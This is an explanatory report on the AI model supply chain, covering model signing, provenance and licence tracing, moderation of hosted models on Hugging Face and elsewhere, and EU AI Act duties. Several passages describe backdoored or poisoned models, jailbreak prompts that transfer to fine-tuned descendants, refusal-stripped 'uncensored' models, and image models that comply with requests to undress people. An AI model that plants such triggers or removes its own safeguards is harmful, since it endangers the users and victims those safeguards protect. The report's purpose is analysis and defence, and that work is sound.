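A publisher can create a pair of keys with a free program and sign the model with the private one. Users need to get the public key from somewhere they trust. If that key is in the same repository as the model, an attacker who takes over the repository can replace both. The publisher also has to protect the private key for as long as users rely on it, because anyone who steals it can sign files in the publisher's name.

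Sigstore, a free signing service, lets publishers sign models without long-term keys. As Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* explains, the publisher logs in with an existing account, such as a company account. Sigstore issues a certificate that links this identity to a temporary key and is valid just long enough to sign one model. The certificate and signature go into a public log. Users can still verify the model years later, because the log shows that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

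The user has to tell the verification program which identity to expect and which login service should have confirmed it. For its Granite models, IBM gives users an IBM email address and the address of its own login service. If a user took the expected identity from an attacker's model card, the attacker's model would pass verification.

Publishers can watch the log for signatures they didn't make. An attacker who took over a publisher's login could still sign two different models, and both would pass verification, although the publisher could find both entries in the log. It therefore seems too strong for Google (2025) to write that Sigstore makes impossible any "split-view" attack, in which different users get different models.

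### What each hub supports

Since March 2025, NVIDIA has signed all the models it publishes on NGC, according to NVIDIA's *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*. Their pages have a "Signed" badge, and NGC's command-line client has a separate command for downloading a signature. One of NVIDIA's examples is Meta's Llama 3.1. NVIDIA's signature shows that the files are the ones NVIDIA published, but the user has to trust that NVIDIA got them from Meta unchanged.

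NVIDIA's *Model Signature Verification* explains that a NIM container automatically compares its downloads with checksums but doesn't check the model's signature. To check it, the user has to find out which version of the model the container uses, download the model and its signature separately, fetch NVIDIA's public certificate and run OpenSSF's program. The certificate also comes from NGC, so an attacker who controlled the service could replace the model, signature and certificate together. A careful user would therefore save the certificate in advance.

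Hugging Face lets publishers sign commits with a program called GPG. Hugging Face's *Signing commits with GPG* explains that Git controls who may upload to a repository but doesn't check the author's name on a commit, so anyone can enter another person's name and email address. If the publisher signs the commit and has given Hugging Face their public key, the website marks the commit as "Verified".

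Users have to trust Hugging Face's "Verified" mark because the site doesn't publish the public GPG keys needed to check it. In the forum thread *Location of Public GPG Keys*, a user reports that checking commits locally with Git gives different results from the website. A reply says that Hugging Face had discussed publishing the keys but had no date for it.

A publisher can also put an OpenSSF signature file in a Hugging Face repository, as IBM does, though IBM calls the feature experimental. Users have to verify the signature themselves, after downloading the actual weights. If they use Git, they may have only small pointer files, whose hashes won't match. Sigstore named Hugging Face as a candidate for built-in verification in 2025, but Hugging Face doesn't appear to have added it.

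PyTorch Hub does not check signatures when it loads a model and has only the optional hash fragments in file names. A publisher could add a signature to the GitHub repository, but the user would have to download and verify everything before calling torch.hub.load.

Google has prototyped a more automatic approach on Kaggle, described in OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025). Publishers upload models as usual, and Kaggle signs them with the uploader's Kaggle identity, checks the signature and shows the result on the model's page. This is much easier for publishers, but it protects the model only after upload, and an attacker using a stolen account can still get a valid signature for a fake model. Maruseac and colleagues recommend signing during training, so that the hub can check that it has received the same files.

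### How many publishers sign their models

Very few Hugging Face publishers signed their commits when researchers last counted. Jiang and colleagues found signed commits in 132 of 63,182 repositories (0.21%). *Signing in Four Public Software Package Registries* (2024) compared Hugging Face with PyPI, Maven Central (a registry for Java packages) and Docker Hub (a registry for containers). For 2023, the results were:

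| Registry | Share signed | Share of signatures that were valid |
|---|---|---|
| Maven Central | 97.1% of files | 72.9% |
| Docker Hub | 1.0% of container versions | 100% |
| PyPI | 0.2% of files | 48.4% |
| Hugging Face | 0.06% of commits | 23.9% |

On Hugging Face, that was about 1,240 signed commits out of 2.02 million, of which 296 were valid:

2,020,000 ÷ 296 ≈ 6,800

Only one commit in 6,800 had a valid signature. The researchers couldn't find out why the others failed because Hugging Face declined to give them access to the keys. They excluded gated models and repositories with fewer than five commits, but including them would probably not change the finding that valid signatures are rare.

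Maven Central stands out because it has required signatures since 2005. News of attacks seems to have made little difference elsewhere, as signing didn't noticeably increase after the SolarWinds attack of December 2020, in which intruders used a software company's updates to reach its customers. PyPI's signing rate fell after it removed features that encouraged signing, and it dropped this kind of signature in May 2023. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that most publishers won't sign unless the hub requires it or does it for them.

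Requiring signatures doesn't ensure that they are usable. On Maven Central, over 99% of the failures involved public keys, most often because the key had expired or the researchers couldn't find it. Sigstore's temporary certificates should avoid many of these problems. Docker Hub's perfect score is less meaningful because its signing tool checks each signature as it creates it, and the researchers could measure only whether a signature existed.

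These figures predate OpenSSF's format. Nobody seems to have published how many Hugging Face models use it, or how many users verify signatures on any of the three hubs. Probably few users do, since so few developers specify a commit hash, which takes less effort.

### What a signature can't show

A signature can't reveal a flaw that was in the model when the publisher signed it. If somebody poisoned the training data to plant a hidden behaviour, the publisher hashes and signs the poisoned weights. The SolarWinds intruders added their code before the company signed its software, so customers got malware with a valid signature.

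A dishonest publisher can sign models too. Mir2k, the account in Düzgün's scan that made its own models harmful after uploading them, could have signed both the original and the harmful versions. Users would have known that the same person published both, but not that the second was dangerous. A signature is most useful when the user already has reason to trust the signer.

The signature on a faulty version also stays valid after the publisher fixes the fault. An attacker who controls a download site could offer that version, and it would pass verification unless the user also checked that it was the latest.

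The signature covers only the exact files listed in the manifest, so it doesn't match a quantised copy. Whoever made the copy can sign it, but that signature doesn't prove which model the copy came from.

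## Where did a derived model come from, and which licence applies?

Users mostly have to trust the publisher's statement of which model a derived model came from. The origin matters because a derived model can inherit weaknesses and legal conditions from the models it was built on.

### Five ways to derive a model

| Method | What the developer does | What the new model takes from the old one |
|---|---|---|
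| Fine-tuning | Continues training on new data | All the weights, slightly changed |
| Adapter | Trains a small set of extra weights | Nothing, but it needs the old model to run |
| Merging | Combines the weights of two or more models, for example by averaging them | A mixture of weights |
| Quantising | Rounds the weights to fewer bits | All the weights, less precisely |
| Distillation | Trains a model on another model's outputs | Behaviour, but no weights |

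Adapters save a lot of space. A block of 4,096 × 4,096 weights has 16,777,216 numbers. LoRA, the most common adapter method, leaves them alone and trains two thin blocks, whose product it adds to the original. If the thin blocks measure 4,096 × 16 and 16 × 4,096, together they contain:

2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 weights, or 0.8% of the original

Hugging Face's model trees have categories for fine-tunes, adapters, merges and quantized versions, but not for distilled models. If a developer trains model A on the outputs of model B, the tree can show A as the parent of the new model and leave out B.

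### The base_model field

The tree depends on the base_model field in each model card. Take three invented models:

```
lab/base-8b            trained from scratch, non-commercial licence
clinic/notes-8b        fine-tuned from lab/base-8b
packer/notes-8b-GGUF   quantised from clinic/notes-8b
```

The card for clinic/notes-8b should contain the line "base_model: lab/base-8b". Suppose that the clinic leaves it out, while the packer fills in the field correctly:

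| | With the line | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Derived models that someone can find from lab/base-8b | 2 | 0 |
| Earliest ancestor that someone can find from the GGUF copy | lab/base-8b | clinic/notes-8b |
| Does the tree lead the GGUF user to the non-commercial licence? | Yes | No |

If the line is missing from one model, the recorded ancestry of every model later derived from it stops there, even if the later publishers are careful. The clinic gets no error message, because its model runs just as well without the line.

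*We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer et al., 2025) reports that fewer than 30% of models on Hugging Face name a parent, though some of the others have no parent to name. Deletions also break links to parents. Of the 33,870 parent models the paper identified, 1,612 no longer existed, and Runway's deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5 alone accounted for 3,038 broken references.

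The declared links still show large families. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) collected data on 1.86 million models for *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*. One of their examples, IBM's Granite 3.1, had 146 descendants over several generations. Of its 18 children, 13 were quantised copies and only two had descendants of their own.

Language models have deeper derivation trees than vision models. Horwitz and colleagues found that over 96% of vision models were one step from the original, compared with 55% of language models. They also found that for about half of the models with descendants, the descendants together had more downloads than the model itself. A model's download count can therefore greatly understate how many people depend on its weights.

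### Working out ancestry from the weights

Fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly, so the weights are evidence of the model's origin. Horwitz, Shul and Hoshen (2024) used this in *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* to reconstruct family trees of models. Their method, MoTHer, links models with similar weights. It treats the model with more extreme weight values as the earlier one, on the assumption that such values become rarer during fine-tuning.

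The 2025 atlas project replaced this clue with upload dates. Among more than 400,000 declared relationships, the parent's upload came first in 99.73%. The newer method works roughly as follows:

1. It takes the weights of 100 randomly chosen neurons from each model and measures how far apart every pair of models is.
2. It treats exact duplicates and quantised copies as having no children, which is true of 99.41% of quantised models with declared relationships.
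3. It goes through the models in order of upload and looks for each one's parent among its closest relatives.
4. If the relatives look like successive checkpoints from one training run, it picks the closest earlier one. If they look like parallel experiments from the same starting point, it picks the oldest of the five closest.
5. For merged models, it uses the parents named in the model card, if there are any.

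The researchers tested it on three families whose relationships they already knew:

| Share of parents identified correctly | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Llama-3.2-1B | Stable Diffusion 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas method | 79% | 80% | 85% |
| MoTHer | 33% | 19% | 51% |
| Always guessing the most common parent | 15% | 25% | 37% |

This is a big improvement, but errors add up over generations. If the method is right 80% of the time and its mistakes are independent, it gets both links in the three-model chain right only 64% of the time (0.8 × 0.8). Publishers had also declared most of the known relationships, and undeclared models may be harder to place.

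Upload dates can also mislead, because a company may fine-tune a model privately, publish the result and release the original later. Hugging Face gave every model from before 2 March 2022 that same date, so the dates don't show which of those models came first. If the true parent is no longer online, the method may identify a sibling as the parent. Comparing weights can't reveal distillation, because distillation copies no weights.

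Someone who wants to hide a model's origin can shuffle its neurons, which changes the order of the weights but not the model's answers. Simple distance measures often miss the relationship after shuffling, so Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, developed a score that shuffling doesn't affect. They compared Meta's Llama-2-7B with ten other public models. Two close descendants scored above 0.99 out of 1, and Code Llama, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Seven models with the same or a very similar design but separate training all scored below 0.001. The score is good evidence of shared ancestry, but it can't show which model came first and doesn't work between models of different depth or width.

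Both approaches need the weights. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (Ogawa, Yamabe and colleagues, 2026) instead measures the probability a model assigns to certain texts. Fine-tuning raises the probability a model assigns to its training examples, and the model's descendants inherit some of this increase. The method identified 74% of parents in small test trees, where guessing would have identified about 17% or less. The investigator has to know which tasks the models were trained on, and the 74% result also required the training examples themselves. The method does not cover merged models.

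### How flagged models spread

Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026), in *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, traced the reuse of 16,977 Hugging Face models in other people's software and models. They call a model vulnerable if Protect AI's public database lists it for one of three threats: code that runs when a program loads the file, unsafe operations that run when the model is in use, or a hidden change to the architecture that alters the model's output when a trigger appears. The entries come from automated scanners, which raise many false alarms, so "flagged" is more accurate than "vulnerable".

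| Where the researchers looked | What they found |
|---|---|
| Code on GitHub | 3,757 flagged models (22.1%), mentioned in 5,040 repositories |
| Software packages | 185 packages from repositories that mention a flagged model |
| Derived models | 419 models made from 136 flagged ones |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 1,239 applications that mention a flagged model |

A mention in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. The most-mentioned model was a tiny Hugging Face model for software tests. The researchers also examined 554 places where code loads a flagged model, and counted 553 as unprotected. That is probably too many, because they included calls that leave out PyTorch's weights_only setting, which recent versions turn on by default.

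Of the 419 derived models, 43 (10%) were also flagged, but they didn't necessarily inherit the threat. A harmful instruction in a pickle file runs on the computer of whoever opens the file to fine-tune the model. It normally isn't carried into the derived model, because the training program writes the new weights to a new file. Harmful behaviour in the weights, however, can survive fine-tuning. Ogawa and colleagues cite research showing that prompts designed to break a base model work better on its fine-tuned descendants than prompts designed for unrelated models do.

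### Why warnings don't reach the owners of derived models

There is no general system of security advisories for models. Hugging Face shows its warning only on the flagged model's page, which someone who fine-tuned the model last year has no reason to revisit.

If a model is found to be harmful, Hugging Face could notify the owners of its declared descendants, since it already records them in its model tree. That would miss derived models without a `base_model` field and any models derived from those. The field also names the parent's repository but not the commit, so if only one version of the parent was harmful, owners couldn't tell from the notice whether their model came from that version.

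Even an owner who got the warning might not have an easy fix. A developer can often replace a faulty library with a corrected release in minutes. But if the fault is in the parent's weights, the owner of a derived model has to repeat the fine-tuning on the corrected parent, and then the owners of any quantised copies have to remake them.

Nguyen and colleagues recommend machine-readable vulnerability records for models, which hubs could pass from a parent model to the models derived from it. These records would help most if publishers also recorded the parent's commit hash.

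### Types of licence

| Type | Examples | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Permissive | MIT, Apache-2.0 | Keep the licence text and copyright notice |
| Copyleft and share-alike | GPL, CC BY-SA | Publish adapted versions under the same or compatible terms |
| Behavioural-use | OpenRAIL | Don't use the model for listed purposes, and pass the restrictions on |
| Company-specific | Llama and Gemma licences | Follow the company's own terms, which can limit uses and require others to receive a copy |
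| Non-commercial | CC BY-NC | Don't use the work commercially |

Apache-2.0 and MIT made up over 60% of the licences that publishers reported in Laufer and colleagues' data. Behavioural-use and company-specific licences are harder to handle, because no program can check whether someone is using a model for purposes such as surveillance.

### Licences that change along the chain

Laufer and colleagues compared 320,065 pairs of parent and fine-tuned child models and found that the licence differed in 14.98% of them. The changes were mostly from Llama, Gemma and non-commercial licences to the more permissive Apache-2.0 and MIT. The Gemma licence, for example, requires anyone who passes on a derived model to include a copy of the agreement, but a user can't learn this from a child labelled only "Apache-2.0". Some changes in the other direction are harmless, since a permissive licence usually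 allows the child to have stricter terms.

Licences are even less likely to carry through from dataset to application. In *Don't Trust the Label*, Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2026) traced 232,270 chains, each with a dataset, a model trained on it and a GitHub application that uses the model. In 62.3% of the chains, at least one of the three had no recognisable licence. Where all three had one, permissive dataset licences carried through to the application 95.1% of the time, and share-alike licences 4.7%. Every other type of licence with significant conditions carried through less than 7% of the time.

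The embedding model all-MiniLM-L6-v2 is labelled Apache-2.0, but of its 21 listed training datasets, nine have no declared licence and three have share-alike terms. The researchers found 1,656 applications that use it. Only 7.1% of models on Hugging Face come with a list of their training datasets, as this one does.

A changed label isn't always a violation. An application's MIT licence covers the developer's own code, and an application that downloads a model when it runs doesn't redistribute the weights. The number of conflicts therefore depends heavily on the rules that researchers apply. Jewitt, Li and colleagues (2025), in *From Hugging Face to GitHub*, checked the same links with three sets of rules:

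| Rules | Conflicts between dataset and model | Conflicts between model and application |
|---|---|---|
| The researchers' own, which cover machine-learning licences | 17.5% | 35.5% |
| The European Union's licensing tool | 12.1% | 3.2% |
| An earlier study of models in software | 1.4% | 1.1% |

Most of the 35.5% are permissively licensed applications that use models with behavioural-use or company-specific licences. The older rules miss these licences, so 3.2% is surely too low. But 35.5% is probably too high as an estimate of real breaches, because it comes from comparing licence labels, and a developer could comply by including the model's terms next to the application's own licence.

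Even a model with a consistent licence label can lack the licence text and copyright notice that the licence requires. Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, looked for the full licence text in models labelled MIT, Apache-2.0 or BSD-3-Clause (another permissive licence). It was missing from 95.8% of them, and only 3.2% had both the text and a copyright notice. They cite an earlier study in which 7% to 15% of packages on npm, PyPI and Maven had incomplete licences. The two studies used different measures, but the gap is too wide for that to explain all of it.

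Jewitt and colleagues warn that reuse without the licence text and notices may fall outside the licence. But a publisher who chose the label "MIT" would struggle to object to ordinary reuse. The more serious risk is that the publisher never had the right to grant the licence. Books3, for example, a dataset of 196,640 pirated books, circulated with an MIT label.

### What the law has not settled

The most basic open question is whether copyright protects weights at all. Copyright normally requires human creativity, but an automatic process calculates the weights. If copyright doesn't protect them, a model licence may bind people only as a contract. It would then be easier to enforce against someone who clicked "accept" on a gated model's page than against someone who got a copy from someone else.

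It is also unclear whether a dataset's licence binds a model trained on it. American courts have reached different results on whether training is fair use, which needs no permission. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the court held that training on books was fair use but that acquiring and keeping pirated copies was not. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. If training needs no permission, a share-alike condition on the data may never apply to the model.

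*Permissive-Washing* describes the law on distributing models with applications as "more settled", because courts have enforced the conditions of open-source software licences. That comparison works only if copyright protects weights as it protects code. The law on distillation is even less certain, because the new model contains none of the old model's weights. The old model's owner might have to rely on its terms of use instead of copyright.

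Until courts decide, a company can reduce its risk by following the strictest licence it can find among a model's ancestors. For packer/notes-8b-GGUF, that would rule out commercial use, provided the company knew that lab/base-8b was the original.

### Bills of materials for AI

A bill of materials is a machine-readable list of what a product contains. SPDX and CycloneDX, two standard formats for software bills of materials, now have versions for AI. They can record a model's supplier, licence, training data and parent models. With a complete set of these lists, a company could search all its models for any derived from a particular faulty model or trained on a particular dataset licensed only for non-commercial use.

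Few such lists exist, and Ajibode and colleagues report that they lack large-scale adoption and tool support. A publisher can write one, or somebody else can generate one from the model card, as the tool in Erfan and colleagues' audit did. A generated list repeats the card's errors and omissions. If the card for clinic/notes-8b doesn't name the parent model, the list won't either, and its standard format may make it look more reliable than it is.

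Dependency lists for ordinary software are easier to get right, because a program usually fails if its developer leaves out a dependency. An adapter also usually fails without its parent model, but other derived models run without theirs.

Software could record a model's origin for publishers who lack the time. Popular merging programs already write the names of the parent models into the model card. A fine-tuning program loads the original model and the dataset, so it could record their names, commit hashes and declared licences when it saves the new weights. This wouldn't help with the millions of models already online, or with publishers who delete the record.

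## Who decides what may be hosted, and what does the law require?

A model's owner can object if someone breaks the model's licence, but the hosting site decides whether the model stays online. Hugging Face lets people publish models first and removes some later, often after a complaint. Its rules are stricter than the law in several areas, but it enforces them inconsistently.

### Hugging Face's content policy

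Hugging Face opened its hub without a content policy, and *Moderating model marketplaces* (Gorwa and Veale, 2023) traces how the rules developed. The first terms of service, from May 2021, allowed the company to remove anything it had a concern about. In August 2022 it published rules for comments and discussions, but for models it only asked users for feedback. A new policy in June 2023 put both under one list of prohibitions. Hugging Face's *Announcing our new Community Policy* (2023) presents consent as a core value and applies it both to what users see and to how models represent real people.

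The April 2025 version of Hugging Face's content policy was still on the site in October 2026, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms (*Hugging Face Content Policy*). The policy bans sexual content created without explicit consent, any sexual content involving minors, hate speech, terrorist content and the publication of other people's private details (ConductAtlas, *Restricted Content Categories Including Minor Safety and Privacy*). It also bans content designed to damage computer systems or gain unauthorised access to them (ConductAtlas, *Prohibited Content Categories Including ML-Specific Restrictions*). Hugging Face reserves the right to extend its moderation as machine learning advances.

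One clause requires uploaders, before they put anything online, to take appropriate steps to minimise the risk that their content could be used to generate child sexual exploitation material or pro-terror material. ConductAtlas lists this as a duty of Australian users, so it may not apply to everyone.

### What Hugging Face can do about a model

The policy quoted in ConductAtlas' *Account Suspension and Termination Authority* includes removal among other measures. Hugging Face's *Ethics and Society Newsletter #3* describes several milder measures for models that users have flagged as high-risk.

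| Measure | Who applies it | Effect on someone who wants the model |
|---|---|---|
| Lower ranking | Hugging Face | The model is harder to find but no harder to download |
| "Not For All Audiences" tag | The publisher or Hugging Face | The web page shows a warning that visitors can click past |
| Gating with automatic approval | The publisher, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | The user has to share contact details first |
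| Gating with manual approval | The publisher, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | The user has to wait for the publisher's decision |
| Making the model private | The publisher, sometimes at Hugging Face's request | Only people the publisher has admitted can download it |
| Disabling or removal | Hugging Face | Nobody else can download it from that address |
| Suspending or closing the account | Hugging Face | The publisher loses access to everything in the account |

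Gating is the main way to control who gets a model without taking it down. According to Hugging Face's *Gated models*, approval is automatic by default, so anyone willing to give their details can get a model gated this way. Publishers can instead choose to approve each person themselves. They can also withdraw access later, as Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* explains for gated collections, but this doesn't delete files already downloaded.

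Gating also doesn't stop people from re-uploading a model. In the forum thread *Gated Repo Permission Still Pending*, a user had waited a long time for access to some of Meta's Llama models, and another user suggested looking for ungated copies on Hugging Face, such as those from the account unsloth. Gating therefore does little to keep out a determined stranger, and works best for a publisher who wants to know who the early users are or to have them agree to a licence.

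Anyone can report a repository from a menu on its page. The form offers four reasons: an ethical issue, a legal issue, a model that doesn't work, or something else. Hugging Face's *Moderation* warns that the report opens a public discussion. This lets other users see and answer the complaint, but it is a poor way to handle some complaints. For example, if a woman finds a model that makes nude images of her, reporting it would draw attention to it.

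Hugging Face also acts on private reports. In *Illegal or restricted content*, the employee no-mad told the owners of a Space that staff had found prohibited material in its gallery after a private report. The owners could still edit the Space, and no-mad offered to reinstate it once they had removed the material or added safeguards. This approach is reasonable when a publisher has been careless, but it makes less sense when the publisher made the tool for abuse.

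### Who decides on NGC and PyTorch Hub

NVIDIA chooses NGC's entries and outside vendors before publication. Strangers can't put models in the public catalogue, so NVIDIA rarely has to remove one over their objections. Gorwa and Veale define a model marketplace by its third-party uploads, and by that test NGC's public catalogue is closer to a shop. The drawback is that when NVIDIA keeps a model out, outsiders have no removal decision to dispute.

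PyTorch Hub leaves most of these decisions to GitHub, which can take down a publisher's repository. If the weights are on another site, that site's rules apply to them.

### Why a model is harder to judge than a post

A moderator can review an entire post or video, but nobody can find out everything a model with 8 billion weights might produce by reading those weights. Gorwa and Veale explain this difficulty by treating a model as both a container and a tool.

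A model can hold parts of its training data. Researchers found that GPT-J, an open language model, had memorised at least 1% of its training data. If a simple prompt can make a model reproduce an illegal text, hosting the model is much like hosting a compressed copy of that text. But a model can also combine harmless facts from several places into a revealing profile of a private person, or imitate a voice saying words that were not in its training recordings. The host may not find out that a model can do these things until people are using it.

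As a tool, a model can do things its publisher never planned. Gorwa and Veale set out three things a moderator could consider: the intended use, the actual use, and the uses that the model's capabilities make likely. The three can give different answers about the same model:

| Basis for the decision | What the moderator needs | A model made to produce nude images of a named person | A language model with its refusals removed |
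|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | Its name, description and examples | Remove it | Depends on how the publisher advertises it |
| Actual use | Evidence of what people do with it | Usually hidden, because people run it on their own computers | Also usually hidden |
| Likely use | Tests and a judgement about the risk | Remove it | Depends on how capable it is and on how much risk the moderator accepts |

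Intended use is the easiest basis for removing a model because the evidence is on the model's page, but a publisher can avoid removal by changing the description. A rule based on likely use is harder to evade but covers far more models. Many general-purpose image editors can undress a person in a photograph, so a strict version of this rule would remove them too. Gorwa and Veale found that Hugging Face's 2023 policy mixed intended and actual use, banning some content for what it was "designed" to do and other content for how people used it.

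### GPT-4chan and the singing Xi Jinping

Hugging Face's first major dispute came in June 2022. The YouTuber Yannic Kilcher had trained GPT-J on posts from a notoriously racist message board, used it to post there more than 30,000 times, and uploaded the model as GPT-4chan. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, criticised the experiment but at first offered to keep the model online with more warnings and without the demonstration on its page. The company then blocked all access, and one user objected that "a model is a tool".

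In 2022 and 2023, Hugging Face removed models that imitated the voice of China's leader, Xi Jinping. Staff removed one that made him sing by relying on a term in the underlying software's licence that banned political use. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Removes Singing AI Models of Xi Jinping* found that similar models of President Joe Biden stayed online. The company later attributed the takedown request to a rightsholder. Gorwa and Veale could not establish whether a government was behind the request. They worry that a host that enforces any licence a publisher chooses can end up removing legitimate satire.

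### Nudification tools

The nudification tools are much easier to judge than GPT-4chan, because their purpose was clear and the policy already banned it. In June 2026, Transformer's *Hugging Face hosts nudification tools targeting a former Trump cabinet official* reported that one user had published more than a dozen adapters for making fake nude images of prominent people in and around politics, including sitting members of Congress and a senior American judge. Transformer and 404 Media had found hundreds of similar tools on the site in 2025. Hugging Face had removed some, but most of the accounts Transformer identified that year still seemed to exist.

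A month later the watchdog AI Forensics examined Spaces, the web applications that people can use without downloading anything. Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026), in *Unmoderated by Design*, describe three tests:

- They collected popular Spaces for 14 kinds of generative task and had a language model read the source code of those that produce images or video. Only 3% showed signs of checking their output, and none checked the user's request or photograph.
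- They gave nine models behind prominent image-editing Spaces an AI-generated picture of a woman and a short request to undress her. Seven complied.
- They set up their own image-editing Spaces, which recorded requests but returned only an error message. In a week they collected 1,081 different requests, of which 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% sought to undress or otherwise sexualise the person shown, and 6.7% concerned a minor.

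By these percentages, about 53 requests in one week concerned a minor:

1,081 × 0.73 × 0.067 ≈ 53

Bouchaud and Semenzin call the 73% a lower bound because they didn't advertise their Spaces for sexual use, but this is debatable. Someone who gets an error message may reword the request, and each new wording would count separately. People with forbidden requests may also try one Space after another, because they have fewer other tools than people editing ordinary photographs. The figure is weak evidence about Hugging Face's users in general, but 53 requests are serious regardless of how many people sent them.

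The findings led to political pressure within days. Loupia (2026), in *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA*, reports that France's high commissioner for children, Sarah El Haïry, referred the matter to the European Commission, the French media regulator and a French police reporting service. In Washington, the Joint Economic Committee (2026) published a letter in which Senator Margaret Hassan asked Hugging Face how it reviews such Spaces and how many it has removed. According to the letter, the company had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' safeguards and had argued that filtering requests or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible.

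The argument is right for downloaded models, since Hugging Face can't see what happens on a user's computer, but it is less convincing for Spaces, which Hugging Face runs on its own servers. A Space can be almost any program, so one filter would not fit them all, but Hugging Face could require image-editing Spaces to include a filter before it ranks them or gives them free computing time. Some developers would evade the rule, but the most-liked Spaces would be fairly easy to check, and AI Forensics checked hundreds with a language model.

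The Next Web sets out the argument against making the host responsible. Hugging Face doesn't build these tools or sell them for this purpose, and the reasoning for holding it liable could also make GitHub or any cloud provider liable for its users. This is a fair objection to punishing a host for misuse it didn't know about, but it is weaker once journalists have sent the company links to tools that its own policy forbids, as Transformer did.

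### Models with their refusals removed

Developers train most chatbots to refuse dangerous requests. Other people publish versions of open models that no longer refuse, often under labels such as "uncensored". Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, reports that the site had more than 6,500 models with such tags in July 2026. It then had about 2.9 million models, so the share was small:

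6,500 ÷ 2,900,000 ≈ 0.2%

In early October, Hugging Face took down a version of the Chinese model GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive cyberattacks. Similar models were still online in November, including another version of GLM-5.3 described as built for offensive cybersecurity. The publisher of the deleted model still offered a version of GLM-5.3 that did not refuse requests, but it was now gated and its name no longer mentioned attacks. Hugging Face did not answer Stokel-Walker's questions about the difference in treatment.

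Judging by these cases, the company may have acted on the model's label rather than on what the model could do. That would fit its policy, which bans content "designed" to gain unauthorised access. It doesn't explain why other models with similar labels remained, though perhaps nobody had reported them.

Critics object mainly to how widely these models are available. Alan Woodward, a security researcher at the University of Surrey, accepts that determined criminals could remove a model's refusals themselves, but distinguishes this from offering the modified model to everyone. George Kurtz, who runs the security company CrowdStrike, warns that open models are approaching the best closed ones, so anyone can have advanced capabilities without safeguards. Anthropic's tests support part of this concern. GLM-5.3 produced working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts, and in a separate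 test it complied with every harmful request once its safety restrictions were removed.

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who develops a tool for removing refusals, replies that the process merely turns a model into "an answering machine" and implies nothing about the user's purpose. Users can have legitimate reasons to remove refusals. A security tester may need a model that will discuss attacks, and a model can refuse harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Andrew Arditi, whose research helped explain how models refuse, told Stokel-Walker that he feels torn.

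GitHub faced a similar dispute in 2021, when it removed code that demonstrated an attack on Microsoft's email servers. Security researchers protested, because publishing such code after a flaw has been fixed is normal practice and helps defenders test their systems. Gorwa and Veale recount that GitHub first proposed banning tools that support ongoing attacks, then settled on a narrower rule against using GitHub to deliver malware in an active attack.

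Under that rule, nearly all models without refusals would stay online. The rule suits a piece of attack code better than a capable general model, because the code exploits one flaw and loses most of its value once people install the fix. A model can help with many attacks, including attacks on unreported flaws. Hosts therefore have a reason to be stricter with the most capable models, but not with all 6,500, since many are probably too small to help an attacker much.

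### Are takedowns pointless once copies exist?

People who oppose takedowns often argue that a deleted model reappears elsewhere, and this does happen. After Runway deleted Stable Diffusion 1.5, a copy was online within days or weeks and later had millions of downloads.

Civitai, a site for image-generation models, provides a larger test. In May 2025 it banned models of real people under pressure from payment companies, and it gave the uploaders a short time before deletion. According to 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People*, users organised an archive and moved about 5,000 of the models to Hugging Face. Civitai had deleted at least 50,000, so the share that reappeared there was at most:

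5,000 ÷ 50,000 = 10%

Despite warning and an organised campaign, roughly nine in ten of the models were missing from this archive. Use probably fell by less than 90%, because some models may have gone to other sites and the archivists may have saved the most popular ones first. But the deletion clearly made most of these models harder to get.

Other evidence also suggests that the choice of host matters. *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025) found almost 35,000 downloadable models for imitating particular people, mostly on Civitai. They had been downloaded almost 15 million times since November 2022, an average of about 430 times each. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (2025) found that sexual AI videos came disproportionately from a small number of models, whose variants spread largely through a few sites. When most users get their models from a few sites, removing a model from those sites affects many people,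 even if many copies survive elsewhere.

A takedown is most effective when the host also supplies the computing power. People can use a nudification Space with only a browser. If Hugging Face removes the Space, they have to find another service or run the model on a suitable computer, and many will do neither.

Taking down language models that don't refuse harmful requests is least effective against people with skill and a strong motive. A criminal group can keep a private copy of such a model or remove the refusals from another one, so these takedowns hinder casual misuse more than organised attacks. Nobody seems to have measured how much harm either kind of takedown prevents, which would require data on victims as well as downloads.

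### When uploading a model brings duties under EU law

The EU's AI Act puts its main duties for general-purpose models on the "provider". Article 3 defines the provider as whoever develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the market under their own name, even free of charge. Placing a model on the market means making it available in the EU for the first time in the course of a commercial activity. Recital 97 mentions direct downloads as one way to do this.

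If a company trains a model and uploads it to Hugging Face, where people in the EU can download it, the company is normally the provider, and Hugging Face is not unless it developed the model itself. A hobbyist who uploads a model with no commercial purpose may not be a provider either, though it can be hard to tell a hobby from a commercial activity. Someone who re-uploads an exact copy has not developed anything, so the original developer's duties probably don't pass to them.

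The duties apply only to fairly large models. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 arithmetic operations and can generate language, or generate images or video from text. This excludes most small models on Hugging Face, including the embedding models near the top of its download rankings.

Under Article 53, providers' main duties are to keep technical documentation for the authorities, give information to companies that build on the model, have a policy for complying with copyright law, and publish a summary of the training content. Open-source providers are exempt from the first two. According to CADE's *European Commission issues guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models*, the exemption requires a free and open-source licence, no charge for the model, and public access to its weights, architecture and instructions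 for use. A model with a non-commercial licence doesn't qualify, even if anyone can download it.

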